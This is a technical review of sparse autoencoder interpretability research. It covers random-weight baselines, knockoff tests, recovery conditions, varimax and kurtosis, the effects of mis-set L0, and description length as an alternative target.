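In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to language models with random weights. In two versions, they replaced the weight matrices of trained Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and the other randomised them too. A third version used the models as they were before training. As a control, the researchers replaced every token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so that two occurrences of the same word had unrelated embeddings.

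The main experiments used TopK autoencoders with k = 32, so L0 was the same for every version. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder and then took the fuzzing test, in which it judged whether the right tokens in a passage were marked. For the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the control were near chance. At the same L0, latents could be almost impossible to describe or about as easy to describe as a trained network's.

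Text has its own structure, which g"ave the random networks' latents something to respond to. A token such as "tasks" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and a random network transforms that embedding without erasing it. One latent in a random network responded to "tasks", another to "small" and another to "Fest". Such latents are sparse because most words are rare, and they are easy to understand, but they reflect the vocabulary rather than anything the network learned.

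Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "tasks" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but tended to stay low in random networks. Some latents in the trained network responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, whereas in random networks, latents that responded to a wider spread of tokens usually had worse descriptions.

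The researchers suggest that a random network could produce sparse latents in two ways. It may preserve structure in its input. If an activation vector is the sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives the sum of a few new directions. The network may also add sparsity. When the researchers passed data through small random networks, the outputs from pure Gaussian noise were almost as easy to code sparsely as the outputs from data built from sparse features. This second possibility is more worrying for anyone who takes sparsity as a sign of real features, because the noise contained no features.

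Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have learned anything from training. Bricken and colleagues, however, could tell a trained one-layer network from a random one by its automated scores, and in Heap and colleagues' own experiments the random versions of the smallest model also scored relatively low. Researchers who fitted autoencoders to chess-playing networks extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts tend to be rare, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be.

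### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In the "frozen decoder" version, each latent's output direction is random and fixed. In the "frozen encoder" version, the direction that determines which inputs activate each latent is random and fixed, and training sets only the activation threshold and the decoder. The "soft-frozen" version lets output directions change, but keeps their cosine similarity to their random starting directions at 0.8 or above.

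The researchers trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows how much of the variation in activations the JumpReLU versions explained, and how well the BatchTopK versions did on RAVEL, the test in which researchers swap latents to change one attribute of an entity such as a city. L0 is 160 for every result except the frozen decoder's range, which also includes higher values.

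| Version | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

On a detection test with 200 latents per version, the fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Many of the soft-frozen latents had abstract descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

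Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but this holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. Training can give a direction a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction while keeping its cosine to the starting point at 0.8. That component is large, since two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen and frozen-decoder versions also have fully trained encoders, which determine when each latent is active. The frozen encoder is the strictest test of whether random latents look meaningful, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

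Even that 30% calls for caution, because with tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with a recognisable theme by chance. Korznikov and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why a frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder, at 0.70, when a classifier had to identify a concept from a single latent. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A new design that clearly beats the baselines would provide better evidence of real features than a high score alone.

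*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) also used a random baseline. It analysed a model of how patients' diseases develop, and compared an autoencoder with a set of random directions, of which only the strongest few were kept for each input. The random features were associated with a broad range of contexts, but they left 67% of the variation in activations unexplained, against 0.2% for the autoencoder. In this case, the random and learned codes differed far more clearly in reconstruction than in the apparent meaning of their features.

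Scrambled copies can also test individual latents. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) gave each of the 512 most active latents in an autoencoder for Pythia-70M a "knockoff", a synthetic latent with matching correlations to the other latents but no link to the labels. A classifier then used both sets to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. A latent passed if it contributed more than its knockoff by a margin meant to keep false discoveries to about 10%, and 129 of the 512 passed.

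The ten strongest latents were active on 5% to 74% of inputs. A 10% density cutoff would have discarded eight of them if it removed the denser latents, or the other two if it removed the sparser ones. Enkhbayar describes the latents that failed as noise or spurious correlations, but a latent for cooking terms would also fail a test about sentiment.

### When sparse coding recovers real causes

Suppose two causes each push a network's activations in a different fixed direction and are seldom active together. The activation vectors then lie mostly along two lines. Any code that reconstructs each vector with one active latent must place its latents along those lines, so it recovers the two causes.

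In their 2025 review, Klindt and colleagues set out the general conditions under which sparse coding recovers the causes behind a network's activations. The activations must be a linear mixture of the causes, so that the representation of an elephant with a pink ball is the sum of the representations of the elephant and the ball. Only a few causes can be active at once, and the layer must have enough dimensions for the number of causes, as the compressed-sensing bound requires. Finally, the method must find the best sparse solution.

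When these conditions hold, sparse coding can recover the causes up to order and scale. The order is arbitrary because renumbering the latents changes nothing, and the scale is arbitrary because longer directions can make up for smaller activations.

Each condition is open to doubt in real networks. Klindt and colleagues tested additivity by summing a vision model's representations of separate images and comparing the sum with its representation of a combined image. They found a good match in ten examples. They also cite a proof that networks trained to classify can represent causes linearly, but the proof applies only when there are as many dimensions as causes, which rules out superposition. A plain sum also loses information about which features belong together, so "blue triangle and red square" has the same sum as "blue square and red triangle". Finding the best sparse code is also computationally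 hard, and the usual autoencoder only approximates it in one step.

Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They mixed 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. Both had the same target L0, so nobody could have used it to tell which code was right.

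When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. The test was hard because the data lay close to the theoretical limit. For 20 active features out of 3,200, K log(N/K) is about 102, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. TopK's success with equally common features shows that recovery was still possible near this limit.

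### How kurtosis identifies the axes

A different line of work reaches a similar conclusion through kurtosis. Since the 1950s, psychologists have used varimax rotation to make the results of principal component analysis easier to interpret. It rotates the axes to maximise

$$\sum_{\ell}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i} u_{i\ell}^4-\left(\frac1n\sum_{i} u_{i\ell}^2\right)^2\right]$$

where $u_{i\ell}$ is the value of input $i$ on axis $\ell$. Principal components scaled to equal length keep the second term constant under rotation, so varimax maximises the sum of fourth powers, which amounts to maximising the kurtosis of the columns.

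Rotation can reveal real structure in data when the underlying factors aren't Gaussian, as Rohe and Zeng (2020) show in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. Statisticians long objected that it couldn't, because under the standard model every rotation fits the data equally well, but this holds only for Gaussian factors. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, independent variables have the same joint distribution after every rotation only if they are Gaussian. With any other distribution, some axes can be told apart from the rest. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax finds these axes when the factors are independent and have a kurtosis above 3, the Gaussian value. Independent component analysis (ICA) developed from the same idea.

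To see why, take two independent causes with equal variance and the same kurtosis κ, measured after subtracting the mean. A unit at an angle θ between them has a kurtosis of

$$3+(\kappa-3)\left(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta\right)$$

The last bracket is 1 when the unit lines up with one cause and ½ when it mixes the two causes equally. The table gives the result for causes that are either on or off.

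| Share of inputs on which each cause is active | Kurtosis of a pure unit | Kurtosis of an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0 | 50.5 |
| 5% | 18.1 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Varimax finds the axes with the highest kurtosis. These are the true axes when causes are rare, because mixing rare causes lowers kurtosis. Mixing causes that are each active half the time raises it, so varimax returns the wrong axes. The causes need a kurtosis above 3, and sparsity is one way to meet this condition. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time meets it, whatever its other values. Almost all autoencoder latents are zero more often than that.

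The table also shows why kurtosis is a poor score for comparing units. A unit that mixes two causes, each with a density of 1%, has a kurtosis of 50.5, while a pure unit for a cause with a density of 5% has a kurtosis of 18.1. We can use kurtosis to choose how to rotate the axes for a given set of activations, because the data limit what each axis can respond to. But the kurtosis of a single column doesn't show whether the unit is interpretable, as the shuffled unit demonstrates.

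In practice, recovery also requires enough data. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, shows that when kurtosis is only slightly above 3, halving its distance from 3 can quadruple the amount of data that guarantees success, though less might be enough. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) proves guarantees for a faster version of the method under the same assumptions.

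Rohe and Zeng applied varimax to a table of which words occur in 300,000 New York Times articles. Plots of the principal components showed streaks running outwards at odd angles, and the rotation aligned the streaks with the axes. People have judged ICA's axes more directly. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022), three annotators took the word intrusion test, and their results showed that ICA's components were more interpretable than the raw word2vec dimensions, though usually at only one of their two ends. ICA doesn't need to set values to zero, so this supports the idea that people find sparse word vectors easier to interpret partly because the axes are better.

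### Too sparse to be right

Even when the true causes are sparse, the sparsest code can be further from the truth than a less sparse one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using data built from five features at right angles, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to be active together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then started another autoencoder at this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first.

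Mixing reduces reconstruction error when an autoencoder has too few active latents to represent every feature, because a correlated feature's latent can partly make up for one that is left out. Suppose feature A is active on 40% of inputs overall but on 60% of those where B is active. The decoder can add a constant 0.4 of A to every reconstruction. If A's own latent is left inactive, the average squared error in A on inputs with B is 0.28. Adding another 0.2 of A to B's latent lowers it to 0.24. If instead A is active on only 20% of inputs with B, subtracting 0.2 of A lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.16.

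Negative mixtures are common because most pairs of subjects rarely occur together in language. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that has a negative Harry Potter component only because the two seldom appear together.

A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the correct features had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compare autoencoders by reconstruction at a given L0 would therefore have rejected the correct one. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high also mixed features but left many latents correct. An autoencoder whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 found the true features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

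Other synthetic experiments also show that autoencoders recover features best within a certain range of sparsity. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered 512 features almost perfectly at intermediate L1 penalties, but not at the extremes. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of 128 features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity across all pairs of latent directions, reasoning that latents which share mixed-in features will point in more similar directions. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that predicted labelled properties from a few latents also performed best at about this L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso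 recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, because its minimum can be broad. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others.

In Balagansky and colleagues' comparison, however, ordinary autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B got higher automated interpretability scores with 32 active latents than with 128. One possible reason is that positively correlated features often share a theme, so a latent that mixes a school with its teachers may look coherent. Negative components would seldom show up in the examples that activate a latent most. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, a lower L0 could make latents easier to describe while making them less accurate.

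### Description length as a target

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose replacing sparsity with description length, the number of bits it takes to send someone a network's activations to a given accuracy. For each active latent, the sender has to state which latent it is and how strong it is. With D latents and B bits for each strength, the cost per token is at most about

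$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

A typical autoencoder for GPT-2, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, needs about 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text has an L0 of 1, the lowest possible, but the paper gives its description length as 13,993 bits. That figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the bracket. The formula requires adding them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The paper's conclusion still holds because the autoencoder has the shortest description, although it is the only one of the three that loses some information.

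Description length also penalises some needless latents that L0 rewards. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or it can have three latents: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both together. The description length here is measured in bits, as the entropy of each latent being on or off.

| Share of inputs with both A and B | L0 with two latents | L0 with three | Bits with two latents | Bits with three |
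|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 9% (nearly always together) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 |

Using three latents lowers L0 in both cases but shortens the description only when A and B usually occur together. Even then, the shorter description may not match the true causes, because it includes a combined latent even if A and B are separate causes that happen to coincide.

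Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The autoencoder with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that could belong to several digits. Sparser autoencoders had latents that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had latents that resembled small fragments. The researchers judged the latents by eye. They also require that a person be able to understand each latent separately from the others, because a short description can be unreadable, as a compressed file is.

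Shuffling a unit's responses doesn't change their entropy, so description length can rule out meaningless codes only when the codes being compared reconstruct equally well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length therefore can't be used to choose an L0 for a dictionary of fixed width, because changing L0 also changes the reconstruction.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) distinguishes an explanation with few parts, which sparsity measures, from one that is short to state, which description length measures. It says that using description length limits unwanted feature splitting and gives a principled way to choose a dictionary's width, but it leaves open how to ensure that features matter for what the model does. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used description length to compare ordinary autoencoders with ones whose latents switch on in blocks. On activations from the image model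 DINOv3, blocks of two to four latents gave the shortest descriptions.

Most of the saving comes from having fewer active items to identify. Identifying eight active latents among 4,096 takes about 8 × 12 = 96 bits, while identifying four active pairs among 2,048 takes about 4 × 11 = 44 bits. Bit counts don't measure whether people find a block of latents as easy to understand as a single latent.

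### True causes and understandable units

Recovering the true causes does not guarantee that people can understand a code, or vice versa. Klindt and colleagues link the two by assuming that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. That seems right for their example, which compares a neuron that responds to elephants with one that responds to both elephants and balls. It is less obvious for related causes. A unit that responds to both cats and dogs is a mixture, but "pets" is as easy to understand as "cats" or "dogs".

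True causes can also be hard to recognise. An object's orientation is circular, so no single direction can represent it, and someone who examines one latent sees only part of the circle. People's understanding also depends on what they have in mind, even though the causes behind the data stay the same. Given *apple*, *orange* and *android*, a person thinking of fruit would pick *android* as the intruder, while a person thinking of operating systems would pick *orange*.

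Existing experiments rarely test the same units for both recovery of the true causes and human interpretability. In synthetic data, researchers know the causes, but these are random directions with nothing for a person to understand, so human judges could not confirm TopK's 99.9% recovery. In real language models, people can judge the latents, but nobody has a list of the true causes to compare them with. Researchers could test both in the sparse TinyStories networks, because they know which neurons produced each layer's output and people can read the passages that activate those neurons.
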